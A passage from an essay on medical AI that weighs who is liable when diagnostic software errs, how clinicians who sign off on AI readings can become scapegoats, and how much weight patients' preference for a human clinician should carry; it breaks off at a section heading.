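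Agreement between the clinician and the AI can also be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues discuss "false confirmation", in which both are wrong and each seems to support the other. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the 97% system's errors, she still approves 18 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000. The patient and the next doctor to read the record will see that a machine and a physician agreed, and will have less reason to question the diagnosis than if either had made it alone.

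## Who answers for an error

Suppose software clears the X-ray of the man with the cough and a radiologist approves the reading. Nine months later, another hospital finds a cancer that was already visible on the first image. He wants someone to answer for this. Many people think this is why a clinician must stay in the loop, since software cannot be responsible for anything. But he could be asking for any of four things:

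- an explanation of how the hospital missed the cancer
- someone who deserves the blame
- compensation for the harm
- a remedy, for him and for the patients who come after him

### Whether he needs someone who approved his X-ray

The radiologist can explain why she saw nothing wrong, but she probably can't explain why the software gave the all-clear. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau point out that a hospital often can't give a reasoned account of a neural network's decision. It can cite the program's overall success rate and perhaps its confidence score, and experts for both sides can offer reasons after the fact. A radiologist who had no part in the case could also give the man an explanation, showing him where the tumour was and how faint it looked. She would need the image, the software's output and a record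 of which version produced it. A good explanation therefore depends on records and on someone skilled enough to interpret them, and a hospital can have both without a clinician approving each case.

A person deserves blame for an error only if they could have known better and acted differently. The people who set the software's threshold, bought it for patients unlike those in its tests or ignored complaints about it may all deserve blame. So does the radiologist if she signed without looking. If she looked carefully and most of her colleagues would also have missed the tumour, she doesn't deserve blame, and perhaps nobody does. Defenders of human approval can reply that a named person takes more care, and that when dozens of people each contribute a little to an error, all of them may escape blame. That danger is real, but naming someone who had no fair chance to catch the error doesn't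 remove it. The hospital could instead name the medical director who chose the system and had months to study the evidence.

Compensation usually comes from an employer or insurer. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that in English law a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence ("vicarious liability"), but the patient must first establish that an employee was at fault. So a clinician who approved the X-ray helps the man get compensation, because he can claim she was negligent and collect from her employer. Under the present law, this is a good practical reason to keep her in the loop, but Parliament could change the law.

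The man needs treatment, which any competent clinician can give. Later patients need someone to find out whether the software misses similar tumours, and to correct it. The radiologist can report the missed cancer but can't retrain the software. Regulations that Britain's medical device regulator introduced in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and to investigate, report and fix serious problems, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

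She may also be distressed by the error without learning much from it, if nobody can tell her why the software failed. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in harming a patient can suffer depression, anxiety and even suicidal despair, but that many also learn something that protects later patients.

### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to someone in the radiologist's position. Elish studied high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, along with the news coverage, and described how people can blame a human who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technological system's reputation.

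Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", who draw legal liability away from everyone else involved as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. In their example, software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgment. If she accepts it and the patient is harmed, she may be liable for a recommendation she had no means of checking. They compare her to drivers in many Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to steer.

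The same can happen to a reviewer who has too much to review. Suppose a hospital gives one radiologist 240 AI-read X-rays to approve in an eight-hour shift. She has two minutes for each, including opening the file and signing. If a careful reading takes five minutes, she needs 20 hours to read them all. She will miss errors for the usual reasons, such as trust in a system that is nearly always right, but also because the hospital has made it impossible for her to do the job properly.

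Her signature still helps the hospital, which can tell the man that a qualified radiologist checked his X-ray. An investigation may then focus on her attention that afternoon rather than on the managers who set her workload. The signature probably won't save the hospital money, because the hospital is liable for her negligence. The developer may benefit more, since a patient who can sue a doctor has less reason to attempt a harder claim against a software company. The signature gives the man someone to sue, but it adds very little to the chance that anyone notices his tumour in time.

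Developers also have a commercial reason to want a clinician's signature. According to Lawton and colleagues, a product that supports clinicians' decisions is cheaper and faster to bring to market than one that diagnoses. The Medical Protection Society, which supports health professionals, has complained that some suppliers' contracts limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026).

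In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith argue that courts in England and Wales would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) calls for new legislation for similar reasons. The society has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members. These are also mostly predictions about how courts will rule, rather than counts of doctors already held liable. The government has promised to review the society's recommendations, and Pulse (2026) reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, is drafting guidance on liability for AI.

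It is still fair to hold a reviewer responsible for missing an obvious tumour if she had enough time, saw the original image and could disagree without penalty. Lawton and colleagues want to give clinicians more control of this kind. They suggest that the diabetes software could predict the outcome of each treatment, including the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. This suits treatment better than diagnosis, because neither of them can choose whether the patient has cancer.

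### Whether a doctor must follow the better system

Once software is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, a doctor who ignores it might be negligent. Froomkin and colleagues predict that American malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use such software. American doctors must use the ordinary skill and judgment of a reasonably competent physician in a similar situation, and new technology can raise that standard. In 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a negligence claim, and by 1961 doctors were clearly required to X-ray injuries. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession's standards did not require it. No other court followed that decision directly.

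Froomkin and colleagues expect software to become the standard even faster, because a clinic can send an image to a remote computer without buying expensive equipment. Hospitals that still relied on human diagnosticians would then be taking a legal risk. But courts can treat a technology as the standard too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, yet patients kept winning malpractice cases that relied on them.

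Froomkin and colleagues worry that laws requiring diagnostic software, though meant to make diagnosis safer, could stop it from improving. Physicians would seldom override the software because doing so would carry a "terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would train fewer specialists, and the medical records used to train new software would increasingly contain the old software's diagnoses. If the old software consistently mistook one disease for another, and doctors treated patients accordingly, the records might never reveal the mistake.

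They consider protecting doctors who override the software unless they are grossly negligent, but worry that doctors would then override it too often. They prefer a rule requiring both the software and "meaningful" review by a physician. They admit that this would be expensive, that some patients might no longer be able to afford care, and that it has a "whiff of the Luddite".

Their worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a reviewer for every patient. A reviewer of a very accurate system may spoil more answers than she corrects, so anyone training new software on her changes would first have to find out which were right. Even her agreement isn't independent evidence, because she has seen the software's answer. A tax on medical AI, which Froomkin and colleagues discuss, seems better suited to the problem. It would pay for a corps of expert radiologists to check the AI's accuracy and create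 new training data. These experts could diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the software's answers, while other patients received the more accurate diagnosis.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026), a lawyer at Oxford, disagrees that superior accuracy by itself creates a duty. He starts from two English cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy that doctors gave without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the court held that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords clarified that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an outdated practice just by finding colleagues who share it.

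Under these tests, Berz argues, a doctor has a duty to use an AI system only if three conditions hold. Regulators must have approved it. An institution such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the health service, must have endorsed it. And doctors must know enough about its purpose, training data and limitations to judge whether it suits their patients. A doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if she can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. Once these conditions hold, she needs a good reason to depart from the system, and "mere unease" is not enough.

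Berz gives several reasons for not relying on accuracy alone. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. It may also do worse for people with rare conditions or from minorities underrepresented in its training data. Doctors know that a new drug has met clear standards of safety and efficacy, but Berz thinks approval of an AI system offers no such assurance.

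An AI that outperforms the average doctor outperforms a weak one by even more. A doctor who thinks she outperforms the AI should have results that show it. The demand for an understandable output is debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that patients do better. If an AI system had equally good evidence, a doctor who ignored it because she couldn't follow its reasoning would be harder to excuse.

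Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than it first appears. Berz accepts that relying on an AI system could become ordinary competent practice through professional custom, even without formal endorsement. Froomkin and colleagues think the duty to rely on AI will arise once it is shown to be superior, while Berz wants institutions to examine the evidence first. Berz's article leaves out generative AI, so it applies more directly to software that reads scans than to the chatbots in the JAMA dispute.

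### The same X-ray under both views

Now suppose the software correctly warns that the shadow on the man's X-ray is probably cancer. His doctor thinks it is a scar from an old infection, overrides the warning and sends him home. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, the cancer has spread.

If Froomkin and colleagues are right about where malpractice law is heading, the doctor faces a serious risk of liability. The patient's lawyer will point out that the software is more accurate than doctors and that she rejected its correct answer. She would be safer under the rule they prefer, because overriding the software would not automatically count as negligence. The court would examine whether her decision was reasonable on the facts.

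Under Berz's approach, the court would first establish whether NICE or a similar body had endorsed the software for X-rays like this one, and whether the doctor could understand the warning. If so, she would need a reason specific to this patient for rejecting the warning. An X-ray from five years earlier with the same shadow might be enough, but a feeling that the software was wrong would not. If nobody had endorsed the software, she would have a good defence if responsible doctors would also have read the shadow as a scar and had logical grounds for doing so. Either way, the man would also have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. If the hospital had a duty to keep the software's output and failed to do so, the court might hold that against it.

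Suppose the software wrongly clears the X-ray and the doctor follows it. Froomkin and colleagues expect her to be fairly safe once the software is the standard of care, because she did what the standard required. The main exception is a diagnosis so absurd that any reasonable doctor would have noticed. Berz would also regard following an endorsed system as reasonable at first sight, but would still expect her to order another scan if the man was coughing up blood and losing weight. She could also be negligent if she used the software on a kind of patient it had never been tested on. And if the hospital knew that the software performed worse for people like him, someone may have had a duty to tell him so.

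In the future that Froomkin and colleagues predict, doctors would face strong pressure to agree with the software. That might improve accuracy where their overrides do more harm than good, but hospitals would be paying doctors only to sign off on its conclusions. Berz's approach gives doctors a reason to keep thinking, though they have to judge in each case whether a court would later accept their reasons.

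In both versions of the case, the man could be badly harmed and receive no compensation. If the doctor's mistake was reasonable, she was not negligent, however advanced his cancer is.

### How 136 clinicians shared out responsibility

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs about AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. Three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians considered four scenarios in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted alone without telling the clinician how confident it was. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it and recorded why. Within each pair, the AI was highly confident in one scenario and unsure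 in the other.

The clinicians rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they assigned more to the three organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to the two individuals (the clinician and the patient) in every scenario. The gap was least clear when the AI had reported uncertainty and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the AI acted alone, the clinicians held the AI company about 0.3 points more responsible if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. They assigned the patient the least responsibility in every scenario, although he had consented to the use of AI.

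The comparison between organisations and individuals doesn't show that respondents thought the clinician less responsible than each organisation, because including the patient, whom hardly anyone blamed, lowered the average for individuals. The respondents also had a personal interest in the answer. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." Most respondents came from a single university hospital system.

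Still, their answers fit the principle that responsibility should follow control. They accepted more responsibility when someone in their position had seen the case and knew that the AI was unsure. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether clinicians would accept as much if they had too little time to learn the case, and a nominal reviewer is in that position. The survey was also about prescribing rather than diagnosis, and a clinician can weigh alternatives more easily when prescribing than when checking whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

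### Paying patients without blaming a clinician

The law could make developers pay more often. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, subject to several defences. But Lawton and colleagues say that software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Act. Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so faults introduced by a later update may not count. The patient must also identify and prove the defect, which can require expensive experts. Roger McMillan, a health-care lawyer quoted by the Medical Protection Society, wants legislation to define AI systems clearly as products.

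Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as a defect. An AI that misses 3% of cancers is not obviously defective if radiologists miss 10%, and the man's cancer may simply have been among the 3%. Lawton and colleagues ask whether courts should compare an AI with a reasonable AI or with a reasonable clinician. A developer that resisted the comparison with a clinician would be admitting that its product may not be good enough to use.

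Hospitals could also be held responsible, because they choose the software, set the workload and can monitor the results. A patient can already sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor staff training, but this is harder than suing over one clinician's mistake. If software diagnosed the man without anyone's approval, there might be no negligent employee for whom the hospital was liable. The law could close this gap by treating the software as part of the clinical team, so that the hospital answered for the software's mistakes as it does for a nurse's. The hospital could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, and it is much better placed than a patient to negotiate a contract that allows this. Lawton and colleagues describe a different proposal, by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and developers would share the risk through a common insurance scheme.

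A no-fault scheme would pay patients without requiring proof of negligence. Berz suggests considering such schemes for limited areas where the way AI works makes it impractical to establish who was at fault. Suppose a health service uses software for a million diagnoses a year, and avoidable errors seriously harm 100 patients. If each receives £200,000, the scheme costs £20 million, or £20 per diagnosis, plus the cost of running it. The man with the cough would have to show that a competent reading would have found his cancer and that the delay harmed him, but not who was at fault.

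He would still need an explanation, and someone would still have to correct the software. A no-fault scheme could also make developers and hospitals less careful, because the fund would pay for their mistakes. Charging more for products with worse records would restore some of the incentive to be careful. Each hospital would still need someone with the authority to switch the software off when it starts to miss cancers.

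## How much patients' preference for a human should count

The man with the cough might not want a machine to read his X-ray, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist and the hospital would compensate him for any error. Many patients say they want a human involved in their diagnosis. What a hospital owes them depends on how strong that preference is and who would be worse off if the hospital satisfied it.

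### What people say they want

Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 adults in German-speaking countries to imagine visiting a health centre with unexplained symptoms. Each person read 12 short descriptions in which the patient dealt with a doctor, a doctor who used an AI system, or a chatbot alone, in cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology or psychiatry. People preferred the doctor alone, then the doctor with AI, and liked the chatbot least. Which of the three the patient dealt with explained about 44% of the variation in trust, and also affected how much people expected to disclose and how closely they expected to follow the advice.

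The illness mattered most when a doctor used AI, with answers about psychiatry differing strongly from those about the other three specialties. Riedl and colleagues suggest that psychiatric patients may see the AI as a distraction that makes them feel less cared for. But they collected their data in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot that could discuss symptoms sensibly.

Cancer patients, by contrast, tend to prefer a doctor with AI to either alone. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* found nine studies of this question, and most patients in them had this preference. In one study, 83.4% of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening. Some patients would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. Patients' answers may depend on whether they imagine AI providing a second check on a scan or a doctor looking at a screen instead of at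 them during a consultation.

Answers also vary with how much people say they know about AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 patients felt positive about health care facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis. The share was 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI and 79.7% among self-described experts, though only 202 people called themselves experts. People who already like AI are also more likely to learn about it, so teaching others about it might not make them as positive.

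Patients commonly worry that medical AI will overlook their particular circumstances and symptoms, a fear that Longoni and colleagues (2019) named "uniqueness neglect". *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* describes this finding and later research on it. In some studies, people trusted AI less than a physician even when it performed equally well and suggested the treatment they wanted. In others, people welcomed an algorithm's advice on medical questions that seemed objective. A patient might therefore let software measure a tumour but not let it decide whether her exhaustion comes mainly from a thyroid problem or from stress in her marriage.

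### What a human is worth in days and dollars

Choice experiments can estimate how much people would give up to have a human, which surveys like these don't show. Researchers offer people pairs of services that differ in several ways at once, such as speed, accuracy and who reads the scan. From many choices, they calculate how much of one feature people would trade for another.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, did this with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. The starting point was a service in which two specialists read each mammogram and both saw the AI's result. For people to accept a different arrangement, their results would have to arrive sooner by:

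- 10 days, if AI replaced one of the specialists
- 21 days, if specialists examined only the mammograms that AI had not rated as very low risk
- 39 days, if AI read the mammograms alone

Australian women wait about 14 days for their results, so no service could deliver them 39 days sooner. The 39-day figure only measures how much people disliked the idea of AI alone.

Greater accuracy made up for only part of this dislike. Pearce and colleagues described accuracy as the share of radiologists that the AI outperformed. By their estimates, raising that share from 75% to 100% would offset slightly less than half of the average objection to using AI alone. They also write that people would wait another week for a gain of five percentage points, but their estimates imply a little under four days.

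The average of 39 days describes neither of the two largest groups in the sample. About 40% of the sample cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI reading mammograms alone. Another 42% objected so strongly that, by the same method, their results would have to arrive more than 100 days sooner to make up for it. The remaining 18% disliked every use of AI and were especially concerned about who owned it and whether it represented all women. The estimates for this last group also imply that greater accuracy put them off, which suggests that the statistical model fitted them badly.

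Across the whole sample, people would wait 28 days longer for software owned by the Australian government than for software owned by an international company that profits from it, almost three times as long as they would wait to keep the second specialist. Some of what looks like a preference for humans may therefore be distrust of the company selling the software, which a hospital could address without hiring more staff.

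*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI the studies covered, but in a Danish and a Singaporean study, people cared most about responsibility. Members of the Australian public put a value of US$79 on AI assisting with radiotherapy instead of acting autonomously. Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay US$3.25 more for a service from a physician with AI than from AI alone. These prices aren't directly comparable, because the two groups had different incomes and were paying for different services.

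In another study, 82 radiation oncology professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level as worth 111 minutes of their time, and keeping AI in an assisting role as worth 32 minutes. They cared about human control, but less than about accuracy. All the studies used hypothetical choices, and none checked whether people later did what they said they would.

### What people do on their own

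Many people already consult chatbots on their own initiative. West Health (2026) reports that one in four American adults, or more than 66 million people, have used AI for health information or advice, based on a survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Digital Health Insights cites a more recent figure of 32% from KFF, a health policy organisation.

In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of respondents said they used chatbots to find out what was causing symptoms, 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and 35% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. The last figure fits the earlier finding that people disclose more when they think no human is listening. Riedl's participants, however, expected to tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor, so people may not be good at predicting what they will confide.

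More than half of the users in the West Health survey consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, so for them it supplemented human care. But according to Medical Economics (2026), 42% of adults who used AI for physical health advice did not follow up with a clinician, and Digital Health Insights reports that one in seven patients avoided a visit after using AI. Some of the skipped visits would have been unnecessary, but polls cannot distinguish these from visits that would have found a cancer.

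Using a chatbot doesn't disprove someone's stated preference for doctors, because she may be unable to see a doctor soon enough or afford one. Surveys usually ask people to compare a doctor and a chatbot as if both were available, but a woman who has a new rash at eleven at night may have to choose between asking a chatbot now and waiting a week for an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% told pollsters that affordability was a major reason for using AI.

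The preferences of people who have had AI screening are better evidence, though the studies are small. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI screening for diabetic eye disease, describes one study in which 50 of 75 patients were very satisfied with it. In another, 12 of 55 would still have preferred manual screening. Patients in both studies liked getting their results immediately. Most of them seem to have accepted a machine for a narrow task with a quick answer.

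### When a preference predicts who will benefit

Patients' preference for a human can matter even if only their health counts, because people who dislike a service may avoid it. Pearce and colleagues predict that replacing one of the two human readers with AI would reduce participation in breast cancer screening by 5.3%, compared with giving both readers the AI's results. They report that about 60 of every 10,000 women screened are diagnosed with breast cancer after a recall. If only 9,470 of those women came, the programme would find about 57 cancers, so one reader and AI would have to find almost 6% more cancers per woman screened to make up for the absences.

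AI might well achieve this. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard double reading. But only women who attended would gain from this, and those who stayed away would lose the whole benefit of screening. Pearce's prediction is also based on what women said they would do, but few women have dropped out of real trials of AI in screening.

The same reasoning applies to one patient. If the man with the cough distrusts software so much that he would ignore its warning and skip the biopsy, he may be better off with a slightly less accurate radiologist whom he trusts. His doctor can test this prediction by asking what he would do if the software found something. If he would have the biopsy, his preference gives her little reason to think that a radiologist's reading would be better for his health.

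When a patient prefers a human because she doubts the software, her preference counts only as far as the facts support that doubt. A patient from a group that was poorly represented in the software's tests has good reason to think it may not work for her. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, call refusal in such a case a rational response to uncertain evidence. The software may in fact overlook how she differs from other patients, the concern known as uniqueness neglect. The hospital should find out how the software performs for people like her before trying to reassure her.

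### The right to refuse a machine

A competent adult may refuse a life-saving operation, even for bad reasons, so it would be odd if he had to accept diagnosis by software. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute its recommendations.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they explain that this right best protects the patient as a political actor. Someone who fears AI's effects on society should be able to act on that fear when he is ill, provided the fear is rational and he can justify it to people who don't share his outlook. A man might accept that the software is more accurate and still refuse it because he doesn't want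 a few companies to control medicine.

The condition about rational fears is awkward in practice because a hospital would have to judge each patient's politics before deciding whether to respect his refusal. Hospitals don't judge a patient's beliefs this way when he refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. It is simpler to base the right on the patient's authority over his own care. Respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* mostly took this view, and many would let patients reject AI even when doing so was unwise.

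Reading an X-ray is different from operating, however, because the software never touches the patient. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that patients in Britain's health service can refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples and which tests to offer. It is less clear whether a patient can refuse to let AI analyse a slide of his tissue. He can decline the biopsy, but then he gets no diagnosis.

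Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's demand that the hospital not use AI on him from a demand that it provide an alternative. They think the first can carry substantial weight, especially if the AI would send his records to an outside company or strongly influence an important decision. The second is harder to justify because it requires staff and money. They also doubt that patients can control every aid a clinician uses to think. For example, a physician could reasonably agree not to enter a patient's history into a chatbot, but she can't forget what she learned from one last week.

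Refusal still needs to be a real option. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. One respondent in the PEG-AI survey worried that if AI reporting became normal, humans might lose the skill to report scans or no longer be available. Honouring the right would then be expensive for a hospital that had employed no radiologists for a decade.

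Patients also need to know that AI is being used before they can refuse it. According to Pew Research Center, 72% of American adults think it is extremely or very important for their provider to tell them when AI is used in their care. Telling patients costs much less than providing a human alternative, so hospitals have little excuse not to do it.

Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in a right to refuse. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them, and also loses its benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer patients will use the right. Ploug and Holm therefore argue for a right to a second opinion. The health system should be mainly responsible for providing it, and it could come from another independent AI.

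A second AI costs little, so a hospital can usually afford to have one check the diagnosis when a patient asks for it. It would have to be a different system, since a copy of the first would repeat its mistakes. This check would reassure a patient who fears error, but it wouldn't help one who wants a human to have looked at his X-ray.

### When the choice lengthens someone else's wait

When radiologists' time is scarce, a patient who asks for a human reader is making a claim on shared resources. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2017), in *Cost-equivalence and Pluralism in Publicly-funded Health-care Systems*, propose that a public health service should provide a reasonable but inferior treatment to a patient who prefers it, if it costs no more than the best one. People value different things, and an unusual choice that costs no more takes nothing from anyone else. The paper concerns treatments, but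 the rule also works for diagnosis if a radiologist's time counts as a cost.

Imagine a hospital's software reads most X-rays alone and passes the uncertain ones to a radiologist. She can read 40 a day, and the software sends her 38. Among 1,000 people with a shadow like the one on the coughing man's X-ray, 100 have cancer. The software misses 10 of these cancers and the radiologist misses 15, and both raise the same number of false alarms.

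The man asks for the radiologist and is the only patient to do so. He waits until the afternoon, when she reads his X-ray in one of her two free slots. His choice has raised his risk of leaving with a missed cancer from 1% to 1.5%, or by one chance in 200. He bears the extra risk and the delay, and nobody else waits longer. If he understands this, the hospital should let him have his way. (If the shadow might be tuberculosis, a missed diagnosis could also harm the people he lives with, and the hospital would have a reason to insist on the better reading.)

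Now suppose that five patients a day ask for the radiologist. She then has 43 X-rays to read each day but time for only 40, so the backlog grows by three a day. After 100 working days, 300 X-rays are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half working days to reach the front of the queue. The delay also affects patients who didn't ask for a human but may need one most because their X-rays were difficult for the software to interpret.

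Each of the five made the same choice as the man, but their choices together harm other people. Wilkinson and Savulescu recognise this kind of problem when they note that a policy of offering alternatives could raise total costs if it led more people to seek treatment, even though no single patient cost more.

The hospital could read the uncertain X-rays first and let patients who prefer a human share the two free slots. Then only the patients who chose to wait would be delayed. But after 100 days, anyone joining their queue would wait about 150 working days, which is far too long for a possible cancer. Most would presumably accept the software's reading instead.

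Alternatively, the hospital could pay for three more human readings a day. At £40 each, over 250 working days, this would cost £30,000 a year, which it could otherwise spend on patients who need an examination or a nurse. It could also charge the patients who ask for a human, but then only those who could afford the fee could insist on one. Other patients might still wait longer if the radiologist did the private readings in hours she would otherwise have spent on the public queue.

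A patient's claim to a human is therefore weaker than the right to refuse. It is strongest when there is spare capacity or the extra cost is small, and it weakens as more patients make it. The human alternative must also be reasonable, so a hospital need not offer a reader who misses half of all cancers, even at no extra cost.

### Children and patients who cannot decide

The man with the cough may accept an extra risk of one in 200 because it is his own, but a mother who insists that only a doctor assess her feverish two-year-old for meningitis would be accepting the risk for her child. Wilkinson and Savulescu focus on competent adults but think their principles are relevant to at least some decisions about children. The principles seem easiest to apply when the options are about equally safe. If the software were clearly better at detecting meningitis, the mother's preference would not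 justify withholding it, though a doctor could also examine the child and talk to the mother.

Her preference still matters as evidence. If she would take the child home rather than accept a machine's assessment, a doctor's assessment is safer than none. She may also notice that his cry is different, and the staff should add that information to the software's inputs. A child's own wishes should count for more as he comes to understand what he is choosing, and a fifteen-year-old might prefer to tell a machine about his drug use.

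A patient who arrives at the emergency room unconscious can't express a preference. If he has left clear instructions against AI, they deserve much the same respect as his other refusals. If he has left none, the staff should use whichever arrangement is safest for him. It would be strange to give him a less accurate diagnosis because other people tell pollsters they prefer doctors.

A woman with dementia may be unable to weigh error rates but still be terrified by a voice from a screen. Her fear is a harm in itself, and it may stop her from answering questions. A nurse could sit with her and ask the questions while the software works out the diagnosis. This meets her need for a human without treating her distress as a considered judgement about whether a doctor or the software is more accurate.

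### Mistaken, changeable and prejudiced preferences

Many people know little about the care they are defending. Only 21% of Pearce's sample knew that two radiologists review each mammogram and ask a third if they disagree. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* reports that most adults would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. Yet adjusting insulin is one of the few tasks in which AI has done better than standard care in a randomized trial with real patients.

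A preference based on a mistaken belief is much weaker evidence of what will help the patient. It also gives him less claim on other people's time, because it is hard to ask someone to wait longer for the sake of an error. But he still has the right to refuse, since competent adults may refuse treatment for mistaken reasons. A doctor should tell the man the miss rates of the software and the radiologist, and then accept his answer. Patients can also trust software too much, as when someone believes a chatbot's mistaken reassurance about chest pain.

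Familiarity with AI doesn't always weaken the preference for humans, though optimists expect it to. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* cites a poll of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University's medical centre. In 2026, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, although chatbots had become far more capable. People may have learned more about AI's mistakes or grown tired of meeting it everywhere. Patients might change their minds in a few years, but they need a diagnosis now. Hospitals should ask again from time to time and avoid basing permanent rules on today's answers.

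A preference about who provides care doesn't deserve support just because a patient has it. If a patient refused to let a Black radiologist read his X-ray, most people would think the hospital should say no, however sincere he was. The main reason is that the request insults her, and granting it would show her colleagues that their employer will go along with the insult. That reason doesn't apply to refusing software, which humiliates nobody, at least if the software has no feelings to hurt.

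The comparison does matter when a patient asks for AI to avoid certain humans. A man might choose the chatbot because the doctor on duty has a foreign name. The hospital could let him use a chatbot that it offers to everyone, but it shouldn't rearrange its staff to help him avoid the doctor. But some requests for a particular kind of clinician are reasonable, such as when a rape survivor asks for a female doctor. Hospitals already have to consider the reasons behind such requests, and they can do the same when a request for a human would delay other patients.

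### "Economy class" or the first good care

If care by AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class", as Wachter put it, wealthier people could pay to see a human clinician while poorer people would have to accept AI. Medical Economics reports that 30% of uninsured Americans already use AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured Americans. Another worry is that a government that has given a poor district a chatbot may feel less pressure to build a clinic, even though patients would still need people to treat them, for example to remove an inflamed appendix.

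Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, suggests that the central question may instead be whether society can use AI to bring high-quality medical expertise to more people. For someone who has never had a regular doctor, AI alone may not replace any human care. In the safety test based on physicians' requests for specialist advice, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following even the worst AI system. Withholding such a system because richer people have something better would leave poorer patients worse off.

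The airline comparison also depends on wealthy patients getting the better diagnosis. If a physician who reviews a very accurate system introduces more errors than she corrects, they could be paying for a less accurate diagnosis than other patients get from the system alone. They would still get her explanations, her physical examination and her company, which are worth having.

Suppose 10,000 people in a district fall ill each year and the only doctor can see 4,000 of them. She diagnoses 85% of her patients correctly, or 3,400, and the other 6,000 people get no diagnosis. Software that is right 80% of the time would correctly diagnose 4,800 of those 6,000, bringing the total to 8,200. Replacing the doctor with the software would lower the total to 8,000. Opponents of AI-only care are therefore right to object to dismissing her but, as its supporters argue, the 6,000 should not have to wait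 for a second doctor who may never come.

It also matters who gets the doctor's 4,000 appointments. Giving them to the people who can pay most would create the two-class system that Wachter's phrase suggests. If they go instead to patients whom the software is unsure about, or who need an examination, everyone can use the same service and some will see a human because their illness requires it. Patients who simply prefer a human could have whatever appointments remain.

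## Where AI already works without a clinician's approval, and what the law requires

Health services already let software do a few tasks without a clinician approving every case, so a hospital that lets software read most X-rays alone would not be the first to give up that approval. These tasks are all far narrower than the consultations in the JAMA essay. In some other cases that sound autonomous, a clinician still approves each output or sets the rules in advance.

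### Eyes, chests and skin

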